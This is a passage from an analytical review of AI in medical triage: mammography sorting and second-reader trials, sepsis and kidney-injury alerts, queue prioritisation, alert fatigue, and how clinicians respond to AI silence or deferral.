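The detection rate also stayed steady partly because the sorting studies chose thresholds meant to keep it steady. Only one of the five, MASAI, was live, and in that study a person still looked at every case. The review therefore contains no live test of letting AI clear cases without a person looking at them, even though Sossavi and colleagues consider that approach suitable for programmes with severe staff shortages, provided there are strong safety checks.

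### MASAI: fewer readings and no rise in missed cancers

MASAI is the strongest single study because it randomly assigned women to the two kinds of reading. It enrolled almost 106,000 women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. An interim analysis of the first 80,033, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.1 per 1,000 without it, a difference that could have been due to chance. In the full results, reported in Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues' *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025), the rates were 6.4 and 5.0, a clear difference. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that false alarms did not rise significantly.

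Interval cancers are a better test of whether sorting is safe than the number of cancers found, because they include cancers that screening missed and that later caused trouble. The extra cancers found might be slow growths that would never have caused harm, while the single reader overlooked dangerous ones. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

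The trial was designed to show that the rate with AI was at most 20% higher, and it did. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial did not show that the rate was lower with AI, because chance could easily explain a gap of this size. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless claims "fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the gap as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses.

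The evidence for better sensitivity is firmer. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 versus 89) and fewer large ones (38 versus 48), but Gommers and colleagues report those counts only descriptively.

MASAI combined sorting with on-screen marks, so its results cannot show which of the two produced the benefit. The marks may account for some of it. In *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues found that when a Spanish programme showed AI marks to both of its radiologists, detection was 9.0 per 1,000, against 5.8 in a comparison group without AI. The recall rate was also higher, at 6.1% against 5.4%. A hospital that copied MASAI's sorting but left out the marks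 might therefore save the same time but find fewer cancers.

### PRAIM: a look at the cases an AI would clear

Germany's PRAIM study is useful in a different way because radiologists read even the cases the AI classified as normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software and some of the study's authors came from Vara, a Berlin company. The software tagged the least suspicious examinations "normal" in the radiologists' worklist.

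The software also had a "safety net": if a radiologist judged an examination normal but the AI found it highly suspicious, the software marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The tag is a screening tool that cannot clear anyone, while the safety net is a second opinion. The thresholds were set using older German images, with the target of tagging about 60% of examinations as normal and triggering the safety net for 1.5%.

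Radiologists chose, case by case, whether to use the software. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with it and 5.7 without it, and recalled women at about the same rate. The safety net appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of those cases, and 204 of the women had cancer. More than half of the extra cancers found were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts. Some of these growths never become dangerous, so some women may have had treatment they did not need.

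The radiologists could choose which software to use, so the two groups of women were not alike. Some read the tagged examinations in Vara's software and then switched to another program for the harder ones. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically, and their checks supported the correction, but it protects less well against bias than MASAI's random assignment.

The AI tagged 262,055 examinations as normal, and radiologists found cancer in 45 of them, or about one in 5,800. Radiologists who used the software recalled 1,905 women despite the tag and found 20 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues modelled a programme in which nobody read the tagged examinations. Readings would fall by 56.7%. Compared with standard reading, recalls would be 15.0% lower and cancer detection would be 16.7% higher, against 17.6% higher in the study itself.

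The figure of 45 may understate the loss. Radiologists who used the software found one cancer per 7,700 tagged examinations, while those who did not use it found one per 4,300. The counts are small (20 and 25 cancers) and the groups differed, but automation bias would also produce this pattern.

Radiologists read tagged examinations faster, with a median time of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for examinations with neither a tag nor an alert. Tagged cases are easier anyway, so the difference does not measure how much time the AI saved. Sossavi and colleagues overlook this when they describe the difference between the study's mean times, 39 and 67 seconds, as a 43% fall in reading time.

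### Replacing the second reader

An AI can also replace one of the two radiologists. It then works as an independent reader, giving its verdict without regard to the radiologist's, and a person arbitrates if the two differ. This resembles a second opinion, except that an arbitrator makes the final decision rather than the first reader alone.

A single reader misses some cancers that two readers would find, and the AI has to make up the difference. In Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues' *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* (2023), a Danish study of 257,671 mammograms, the first reader alone found 63.7% of cancers, while two readers with arbitration found 73.9%.

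The main live test is ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, in which two radiologists and an AI read the mammograms of more than 55,000 women. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists did not see the AI's results, and that a high AI score sent a case to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had picked it. The researchers could therefore compare different pairs of readers on the same women. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that one radiologist and the AI together found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250. This showed that the AI was no worse than the second radiologist, but not that it was clearly better.

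Replacing a reader halves the first readings, but it can increase arbitration. In the simulations that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, arbitration rose by 32% in Turkey, by 38% or 78% in Denmark depending on the threshold, by 270% in a study of British and Hungarian sites, and by 113% or 305% in Australia. In ScreenTrustCAD, arbitration fell by 21%.

A short formula explains why the results differ so much:

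Disagreements = cases the first reader flags + cases the second reader flags − 2 × cases both flag

Suppose two radiologists each flag 40 women in 1,000, with 25 in common, so they disagree about 30. If an AI replaces one of them, flags 60 women and has only 20 in common with the remaining radiologist, the disagreements double to 60. An AI tends to produce more arbitration when it flags many cases or flags different cases from the radiologist, but those differences are also what make a second reader useful. Arbitration fell in ScreenTrustCAD, probably because the AI's threshold was so strict that on its own it would have led to about half as many recalls as the two radiologists.

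Sossavi and colleagues warn that replacing a reader may simply shift the work to arbitration. Whether it does depends on who arbitrates. In the worst Australian scenario, every 100 women screened required 100 fewer first readings but 15 more arbitrations. If one person arbitrates, the programme still saves time unless an arbitration takes nearly seven times as long as a first reading. If three people meet, the minimum in German programmes, the time saving disappears once their meeting takes a little over twice as long as a first reading. In Denmark, arbitration rose by only one or two cases per 100 women, so it was much less likely to cancel the time saving. Even then, the extra work may fall on the most senior radiologists, who are the hardest to replace.

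A programme can avoid arbitration by recalling every woman whom either reader flags, but more women then have to return for further tests. In a German simulation, this rule detected the same 115 cancers as two radiologists, but recalls rose from 2,390 to as many as 4,551.

### Two roles in one trial

A British trial called EDITH is now testing both arrangements in the same programme. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that recruitment has begun and that nearly 700,000 women will receive an invitation. The official page, University of Warwick's *EDITH*, gives a target of 660,000 women at 30 centres. According to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), chance decides which of three arrangements a centre uses on a given clinic day:

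- Two experts read the images without AI.
- One expert reads the images, and the AI then acts as the second reader.
- The AI goes first. One expert reads the images if the AI rates the likelihood of cancer as low, and two experts read them if it is high. A very high score always leads to arbitration. The experts can see the AI's rating.

At least one person looks at every image. The researchers want to know whether either AI arrangement finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, roughly the gain in MASAI, without recalling more than two extra women per 1,000. They will also follow the women for interval cancers. However, they plan to compare the AI arrangements with standard reading, not with each other, so the trial may not show whether the two roles differ slightly.

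EDITH should add most to the evidence on AI as an independent reader, which has been studied less in live use. In ESMO Daily Reporter's *Will AI reshape breast cancer screening?*, the oncologist Suzette Delaloge points out that nobody has formally demonstrated the value of AI in second reading, and she looks to the British trial for an answer. Enrolment continues until November 2028, so the wait will be long. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

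### Where specialists are scarce

In Sweden and Germany, the alternative to the AI is a second trained reader, but in many poorer countries it is often no examination at all, which makes an imperfect AI much more attractive there.

Suppose 1,000 people with diabetes need an eye examination, 100 of them have referable disease, and the only specialist has time to see 200. If the specialist sees 200 people at random, about 20 of them will have the disease, and the clinic will miss about 80 others who have it. An AI with a sensitivity of 87%, like IDx-DR's, and a specificity of 90% would flag 177 people, including 87 with the disease. The specialist could see everyone flagged, and the clinic would miss 13 people with the disease.

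In 2023, Abràmoff, Whitestone and colleagues published *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, which measured the gain in specialists' time at a clinic in Bangladesh. They assigned 105 clinic days, with 993 diabetic patients, to run with or without the AI's diagnosis. On AI days, patients whom the software cleared could finish their visit without seeing the specialist. The clinic completed 1.59 visits per specialist hour on AI days, 40% more than the 1.14 on other days.

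Part of this result follows from the trial's definition of a complete visit, which included visits that the AI ended. The trial therefore shows that the AI saves time even with the delays of a working clinic, but it does not show that the cleared patients were healthy. Abràmoff also founded the company that makes the software.

In Rwanda, the benefit came from faster results. Mathenge, Whitestone and colleagues described the trial in 2022 in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy on Referral Service Uptake*. The AI flagged 275 of 823 patients. Half heard immediately that they needed to see a specialist, and the other half heard three to five days later, after a person had graded their photographs. Within 30 days, 51.5% of the first group and 39.6% of the second had gone to the specialist. The difference was barely statistically significant, and almost half of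 the patients with an immediate result did not go. Even so, a more accurate human reading is of little use if it arrives after patients have gone home and are less likely to return.

### Sorting research papers

Systematic reviews pose the same sorting problem outside the clinic. Researchers try to find every study on a question, so they search databases broadly and then read thousands of abstracts to discard the irrelevant ones. Sossavi and colleagues found 5,307 records and included 13 in their review, or about one in 400. That base rate is even lower than that of breast cancer at screening.

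ASReview, a free program that van de Schoot, de Bruin and colleagues presented in 2021, reorders abstracts as a researcher screens them. The researcher marks a few as relevant or irrelevant, and the software learns from the marks and shows the abstract it rates most likely to be relevant next. This repeats until the researcher stops. Nobody reads the remaining abstracts, so the stopping point acts as a threshold.

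The developers tested the program on four finished reviews, one of them about faults in software. To find 95% of the relevant papers, a researcher would have had to read between 8% and 33% of the abstracts. For a search of 5,307 records, that is roughly 425 to 1,750 abstracts.

These were also simulations, in which the developers already knew how many relevant papers there were and could tell when the program had found 95% of them. A working researcher has to guess when to stop, perhaps after a long run of irrelevant abstracts. The fourfold range between the reviews also makes it risky to borrow a stopping point from another topic. Researchers can often recover a missed paper, though, because other papers in the review may cite it.

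### When to put the AI first

An AI suits the screening role when there are many cases, few of them are true cases, experts are scarce and people can tolerate the consequences of a miss. If few cases are true, most can be cleared, whereas in a clinic where half the patients are ill, screening saves much less work. The shortage of experts matters because saving their time is usually the main benefit. In the middle range of Dai and Singh's example, even a small cost per consultation was enough to favour the screening tool.

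Whether a missed case is tolerable is the hardest condition to judge. A missed breast cancer is serious, but the woman will receive another screening invitation in two or three years, and she can see a doctor if she notices a lump before then. There is usually a similar second chance to catch mild retinal disease. Stroke patients have no such second chance, so an AI that cleared their scans without human review would need to miss almost no strokes.

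The most serious objection to screening is that nobody checks the cleared cases. Human readers miss cancers too, but a different radiologist may catch them at the next round. Software that misjudges one type of tumour may well misjudge it again, so repeat screening offers less protection than it seems to. Updates can also change which cases the AI clears, and Vara updated its product ten times during PRAIM. Even researchers often fail to look for missed cancers. They checked women with negative results against a cancer registry in only seven of the 13 studies in the Sossavi review.

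Most cases that people clear also go unchecked, and in MASAI, standard reading by two radiologists missed about a quarter of the cancers. A programme can look for the AI's misses by following cleared patients through registries and having people re-read a sample of their images. It can also keep one reader for every case, as MASAI did, and accept a 44% cut in reading workload instead of the 57% in PRAIM's model.

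The reply is convincing for screening with one human reader, because a large randomised trial supports it. The case for clearing mammograms without a human reading them is weaker, since it rests on simulations and on PRAIM's model. PRAIM's counts suggest that such a programme would miss one cancer that radiologists would have found for every 4,300 to 7,700 women it cleared. A country with too few radiologists might reasonably accept that rate, if its law allows it, but neither MASAI nor EDITH tests the estimate.

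## Alerts: interrupting people for urgent cases

An alert can interrupt a doctor or move an urgent case up a queue. A warning that pops up while a doctor is busy with another patient distracts the doctor every time, even when it is wrong. Moving a scan with a suspected brain bleed to the top of a radiologist's list interrupts nobody, but it makes other cases wait longer and achieves nothing if there is no queue.

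Either kind of alert is useful only if it arrives before people would have noticed the problem anyway and someone can then do something that helps. Suppose a system correctly flags 16 patients. If doctors had already recognised the problem in 8 of them and can effectively treat 6 of the other 8, the system has helped at most 6 people, although accuracy figures would usually include all 16.

### How many alarms are false

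The table uses an example of 1,000 hospital patients, of whom 20 (2%) are developing a dangerous condition, and a system with a sensitivity of 80%. It compares two levels of specificity and assumes that staff need five minutes to check each alert.

| Per 1,000 patients | Specificity 90% | Specificity 98% |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 16 | 16 |
| False alerts | 98 | about 20 |
| Cases missed | 4 | 4 |
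| Share of alerts that are true | 14% | 45% |
| Time to check every alert | 9.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Alerts for each patient helped, if 6 are helped | 19 | 6 |

At a specificity of 90%, false alerts far outnumber true ones because the base rate is low, as in Lodi. Raising specificity to 98% removes four fifths of the false alerts.

If a hospital got the higher specificity by raising the same model's threshold, it might catch only 12 of the 20 patients. It would then avoid 78 false alerts but miss 4 more cases. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what clinicians do in response to an alert. Finding one patient early may justify twenty needless glances at a chart but not twenty needless courses of strong antibiotics.

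### How much time a queue jump saves

If a radiologist has a list of 20 scans that take 6 minutes each to read, and one urgent scan is equally likely to be anywhere in the list, on average it has 9.5 scans ahead of it and waits 57 minutes. Moving it to the front removes that wait. In a list of two scans, the average wait is 3 minutes, so reordering hardly matters.

The radiologist doesn't read any faster, so the total waiting time stays the same. The scans that the urgent one overtakes each wait 6 minutes longer, which is usually a good trade. The trade gets worse when the AI makes errors. The next table assumes that the AI also flags 4 of the 19 non-urgent scans and the radiologist reads all flagged scans first.

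| The urgent scan | Average wait before reading starts |
|---|---|
| No AI, scans in random order | 57 minutes |
| Flagged, with no false flags | 0 minutes |
| Flagged, with 4 false flags | 12 minutes |
| Missed by the AI, with 4 false flags | 69 minutes |

With a sensitivity of 80%, the average wait for an urgent scan would be about 23 minutes, still much less than 57. But the patients whose scans the AI misses wait longer than they would have without it. The AI also saves less time if the doctors who order scans already mark the urgent ones, because it then helps only with the emergencies nobody suspected.

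### Sepsis: many alerts, uncertain benefit

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Sepsis is an obvious candidate for alerts because early treatment saves lives and doctors often miss the first signs. Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. It missed 67% of the sepsis cases and still raised alerts on 18% of patients, according to NHLBI, the US heart, lung and blood institute. Based on these numbers, only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

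Many of the correct alerts may also have come too late to help. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* gives the model's accuracy as 87% over the whole hospital stay, 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% when they used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. Accuracy here is best read as the chance that the model ranks a patient with sepsis above one without it, so 50% would be no better than guessing. It probably fell partly because the model used antibiotic orders as an input. When a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics, the score rose and triggered an alert for a condition the doctor already suspected.

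Epic replaced the model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The new version performed better than the old one at every site. To compare the sites, the researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of cases before they met the criteria for sepsis.

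| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead over clinicians | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| High scores per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The last row is much worse than the second because the model rescores each patient every 15 minutes, so one patient can produce dozens of high scores. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours cuts the volume a lot, but the remaining alerts are no more accurate. The first row shows the risk of borrowing another hospital's threshold, since a hospital that copied Emory's threshold of 37 might miss far more cases than Emory does.

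The lead times are encouraging, since several hours is long enough to order tests and start treatment. However, they cover only patients whom the model flagged first, so they don't show how often doctors were ahead of the model. The sites were also using the new model's alerts, which can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. Both are part of the study's definition of sepsis, so the alerts may have made the model look somewhat more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

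The best-known evidence that a machine-learning alert might reduce deaths comes from TREWS, an early-warning system from Johns Hopkins University. Adams, Henry and colleagues published the main study in 2022. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, the system monitored 590,736 patients in five hospitals. The main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, patients' risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

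That comparison is between prompt and slow responses to an alert, so it includes no patients without an alert. The response times were also not randomized. Wards that confirm alerts quickly probably also have enough nurses, and patients with obvious sepsis may get both a quick confirmation and quick treatment. The adjustment can remove only the differences that the hospitals recorded. The study therefore supports responding quickly to good alerts, but it doesn't directly estimate the effect of installing them.

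Randomised trials provide more reliable evidence but show smaller effects. The same review describes one with 598 emergency patients, in which a warning flag also notified a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and the median number of days patients spent alive and out of hospital over the next 28 days rose from 22.5 to 24.1. In a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median time fell only from 50 to 46 minutes because the hospital already gave antibiotics quickly.

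### The Saudi trial

The largest randomised test of sepsis alerts, *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024), did not use AI. Its alert appeared when a patient had at least two of three signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state) within 12 hours. The trial is still relevant to AI alerts because a more accurate model would rely on the same nurses and doctors to respond. According to the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the message went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team, and both the nurse and the physician had to acknowledge it.

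The trial had a stepped-wedge design. All wards began with silent alerts, which the software recorded without showing them to anyone. Every two or three months, a few more wards switched to visible alerts, in random order. The analysis covered 60,055 admissions to 43 wards in five hospitals between 2019 and 2021.

After adjustment, patients on wards with visible alerts were 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days (confidence interval 7% to 23%). But the raw death rates were practically the same, 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% without. There are good reasons to adjust, because most of the visible alerts in a stepped-wedge trial come late, and the later months of this one fell in the pandemic. According to a detailed appraisal by Critical Care Reviews, 11.8% of patients in the alert group had covid on admission, against 5.2% of the others. The alerts saved lives if the statistical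 model handled these changes correctly, but death rates were low to begin with, so even a slight error could mean that the benefit was much smaller or absent.

The alerts changed care. Among patients who triggered one, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours when the alert was visible, compared with 6.8% when it was silent. But patients in the alert group also more often needed an emergency resuscitation team (1.0% versus 0.6%), started dialysis (4.5% versus 3.6%) or caught *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that often follows antibiotics (0.6% versus 0.5%). These differences remained after adjustment. The infection result at least is plausible, because treating more patients for suspected sepsis means treating more people who don't have it.

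British hospitals had mixed results too. In *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts*, Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues studied four hospital groups, each with its own simple algorithm. Deaths among patients with serious infections fell in all four after the hospitals introduced alerts, but only one fall was statistically significant once the researchers allowed for existing trends and changes in the patients. In interviews, staff said that the alerts worked better on general wards than in intensive care, where nurses already watch patients closely. They also said that alerts worked better in hospitals with an emergency team on call day and night. Those answers fit the two conditions for a useful alert, that it comes before staff have noticed the problem and that someone can act on it.

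Kshatri (2026), in *From AUC to Action*, cites a more favourable figure from emergency departments, where a meta-analysis of 22 studies with 19,580 patients found that alert systems were associated with 19% lower mortality. Kshatri still argues that hospitals should judge an alert by whether it changes care safely, because effects on care have varied widely and a more accurate model may not change care.

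### Kidney injury: alerts without a treatment

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. It causes no symptoms at first, and hospitals record it in fewer than half of the patients who have it, so an alert would often be news to the doctor. The second condition is harder to meet, because no proven treatment exists that a doctor could start on seeing the alert.

Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, randomly assigned 6,030 patients in six American hospitals to a pop-up alert or usual care. This alert also followed a fixed rule, based on a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. It appeared each time a doctor or other prescriber opened the patient's record, until that person clicked to agree or disagree. They then didn't see it again for 48 hours. The trial generated 226,316 alerts,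 about 38 per patient, including silent ones in the usual-care group.

Doctors ordered slightly more fluids and urine tests for patients with the alert, and recorded the condition more often. Within 14 days, 21.3% of these patients had died, needed dialysis or had worsening kidney injury, compared with 20.9% of those without the alert.

The average hid a disturbing difference between hospitals. At the two that did not train doctors, 15.6% of patients with the alert died (59 people), compared with 8.6% of those without it (33 people). The four teaching hospitals had no such increase. Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare the hospitals, but decided to group them by teaching status only after seeing the results. The two non-teaching hospitals had only 765 of the patients, so chance may explain part of the gap. The changes in care did not seem to explain the extra deaths. Still, the researchers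 had obtained permission to skip patients' consent because an alert was considered unlikely to affect their welfare, and hospitals can no longer assume that after this result.

Later work has not found that these alerts save lives. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Mortality was no lower with alerts, although kidney injury progressed less often, and patients received more dialysis. In a further randomised trial by Li and colleagues, reported by HCPLive in 2024, alerts again changed care but did not improve kidney function or other outcomes in the short term.

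Warning doctors earlier and giving them more help may not prevent harm. In *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients*, Churpek, Fatima and colleagues (2026) used machine learning to find 180 patients whose kidneys had not yet failed but probably would. Half saw a kidney specialist, while the rest saw one only if their own doctors asked. Kidney injury developed in 42% of the first group and 36% of the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

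Pharmacy Times' *Early Nephrology Consultation Triggered by AI Fails to Prevent Acute Kidney Injury* (2026) reports that the patients' own doctors fully followed only 48% of the specialists' recommendations. For changes to drugs and fluids, they followed 68% when they had asked for the consultation and 41% when the AI had prompted it. Doctors who ask for help have already decided there is a problem. In the AI group, the specialist advised on a problem that did not yet exist, and the doctors may have found the advice less pressing.

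F. Perry Wilson, who led the 2021 trial, has a half-serious "Grand Unified Theory of Electronic Alerts" to explain why alerts disappoint. Its first line, in the slides for *A Trial of a “Kidney Action Team” for Hospitalized Patients* (Wilson, 2025), is that the provider already knows what is wrong with the patient.

### Heart tracings, strokes and chest X-rays

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a randomised trial in Taiwan with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. The AI read each patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and warned the physician if the patient seemed likely to die. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients. The confidence interval only just excludes no effect (hazard ratio 0.83,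 interval 0.70 to 0.99).

Nearly all the benefit was among patients whose tracings the AI rated high-risk, as one would expect if the alerts caused it. These patients also received more intensive care when their physicians got the warning. The alert seems to have met both conditions for being useful. The warning was probably new to physicians, who can't easily see a general risk of death in a tracing, and a hospital can respond by watching and treating a patient with a failing heart more closely. A similar trial in another health system would make the result more convincing, because a "high risk" warning doesn't identify a particular disease and the physician has to work out what to do.

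The case for speed is clearest in stroke. When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, the patient loses brain tissue until the clot is removed. A specialist can often pull it out through a tube. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes a stepped-wedge trial, at four stroke centres in the Houston area, of software that looked for blocked arteries on brain scans and sent alerts to the stroke team's phones. Among 243 patients who had a clot removed, the time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell by 11 minutes.

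In this trial, the alert shortened a chain of phone calls to a team that was ready to operate. Saving eleven minutes is useful, but the trial was far too small to show whether patients recovered better. It also took place in large centres with specialists on site. A small hospital that has to transfer its patients might gain more time from an early alert, or might lose that time waiting for an ambulance.

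A chest X-ray for suspected lung cancer is at the other extreme. Prioritising it may get it read hours or days sooner, but if nothing else changes, the patient may then wait weeks for a CT scan. A study that measures only how quickly radiologists read the flagged images can therefore report a large improvement that patients never notice. LungIMPACT, a British trial of AI prioritisation for chest X-rays, uses more demanding measures: the time to a CT scan and to a diagnosis of lung cancer.

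Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, observes in *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) that triage software can slow radiologists down, because they have to track down each detection and decide whether it is real.

### Alert fatigue

How often staff acknowledge alerts varies widely. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that in 2023, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from Epic's first sepsis model. In the Saudi trial, nurses and physicians acknowledged more than 70%. However, the Saudi wards required an acknowledgement, and staff can acknowledge an alert without acting on it.

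Low response rates have several possible causes that call for different remedies. Staff may have stopped noticing the alerts, which is fatigue in the strict sense. They may notice but reasonably judge that an alert with a one-in-eight chance of being right can wait. Or they may already be treating the patient. A log of dismissed alerts looks the same in all three cases, so a hospital has to check whether staff respond more slowly to the true alerts as well, and whether patients come to harm as a result.

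Air traffic controllers rely on software that warns them when two aircraft may come too close. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 of these alerts at five American control centres. Nearly half were false. Controllers at the centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but showed no sign of neglecting the true ones or reacting to them more slowly. Often they had changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

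People therefore do not necessarily neglect alerts when many are false. But the comparison makes hospital alerts look more manageable than they are. About half of the controllers' alerts were true, while Epic's newer model was right about only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged. A controller is already watching the two aircraft on a screen and can check an alert at a glance, while a doctor may have to leave one patient, open another's record and look through a day of test results. The aviation data suggest that the effort of checking an alert matters as much as the share of alerts that are false, but they give no reason to think that doctors could cope with 20 or 30 alerts per case.

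Better accuracy alone may not solve the problem either. *When AI Becomes Extra Work* (Modi, 2026) describes research by McDonald and colleagues in which clinicians who received more alerts reported more workload and emotional exhaustion, even when the alerts had become more accurate. This association may not be causal, since busy wards probably have both more alerts and more tired staff. Still, people plausibly get tired of being interrupted even when the interruption is justified.

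The most direct remedy is to interrupt fewer people less often. A hospital can put moderate-risk patients on a watchlist that a nurse reviews at set times, and save interruptions for cases that cannot wait. This makes a large difference for Epic's newer model, because one in every 4 to 8 high scores belongs to a patient who develops sepsis at some point in the stay, but only one in 21 to 35 belongs to a patient who develops it within the next 12 hours. AI Consult, a tool for clinics in Kenya, makes a similar distinction with its red and yellow warnings. The hospital could also send alerts to someone whose job is to check them, as in the trial with the pharmacist.

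### What people make of silence

An alert system produces no alert for most patients, and clinicians may find this reassuring, which is partly justified. In the first example of this section, 2% of all patients were ill, but only about 0.4% of those without an alert were. A doctor is therefore right to worry less about patients without an alert, provided that the system catches 80% of cases in that hospital.

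The absence of an alert can also mean that the system could not score the patient. Epic's newer model cannot give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count. Depending on the hospital, between 10% and 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour and before a count was available. A busy doctor may not be able to tell these unscored patients from those the model scored as low-risk.

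In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested what clinicians do when an AI openly declines to give an opinion. This approach, called selective prediction, hides the AI's output when it is likely to be wrong. Designers usually assume that people then decide as they would have without AI.

In the experiment, 259 clinicians from nine American states each read nine descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure. The patients could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these or none, and each disease has its own standard treatment. Everyone handled the first three cases alone. For the other six, one group saw the AI's score for every disease, right or wrong. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each wrong score. To make this more realistic,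 the researchers also withheld a few correct scores, which made up about 11% of all those withheld. Clinicians in this group first had to tick a box confirming that the message said nothing about whether the patient had the disease.

The table covers only the diseases on which the AI would have misled people.

| | No AI | Wrong score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
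| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong scores prevented the unneeded treatments they would have caused, but it did not reduce missed treatments. Clinicians who were told that the AI gave no opinion failed to treat about as often as those who saw the wrong scores, and significantly more often than they did without AI.

They may have taken "no opinion" to mean "no disease", despite the box they had ticked, or the scores still on the screen may have drawn their attention. If the AI rates pneumonia as likely and defers on heart failure, a doctor may treat the pneumonia and think less about the heart. Experience with decision-support tools may help, as the rate of missed treatments rose by only 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used them before, compared with 13 among the rest. But the experienced group also included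 more physicians and older people, and the study was not designed to compare such groups.

The experiment has weaknesses. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could have contributed to the later errors, and nobody was treating a real patient. It also tested a message that appeared next to other scores, whereas an alert system shows nothing when it raises no alert. But an explicit message should, if anything, be harder to misread than a blank space. A hospital that relies on alerts would be wise to show whether the system has assessed a patient.

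### Summary or recommendation in an emergency

The remaining choice is whether an urgent message should summarise the facts and leave the conclusion to the doctor, or recommend an action. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, compared the two in emergency care for badly injured children. The team has minutes to decide whether a child needs a blood transfusion or brain surgery, while new findings keep coming in.

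The researchers asked 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other clinicians to work through 12 simulated cases under time pressure. A recorded voice read out the findings one at a time. In some cases the participants had no other help. In others, a display listed the findings as the voice announced them and marked abnormal ones. In the rest, the display also showed a risk estimate and a recommendation once the voice had finished. The researchers had scripted the "AI", and a quarter of its recommendations were wrong.

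With the summary and the recommendation, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as without help (confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7). With the summary alone, they were 1.26 times as high, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The direct comparison between the two displays was also inconclusive, so these results do not show that the recommendation made the difference. Neither display slowed people down.

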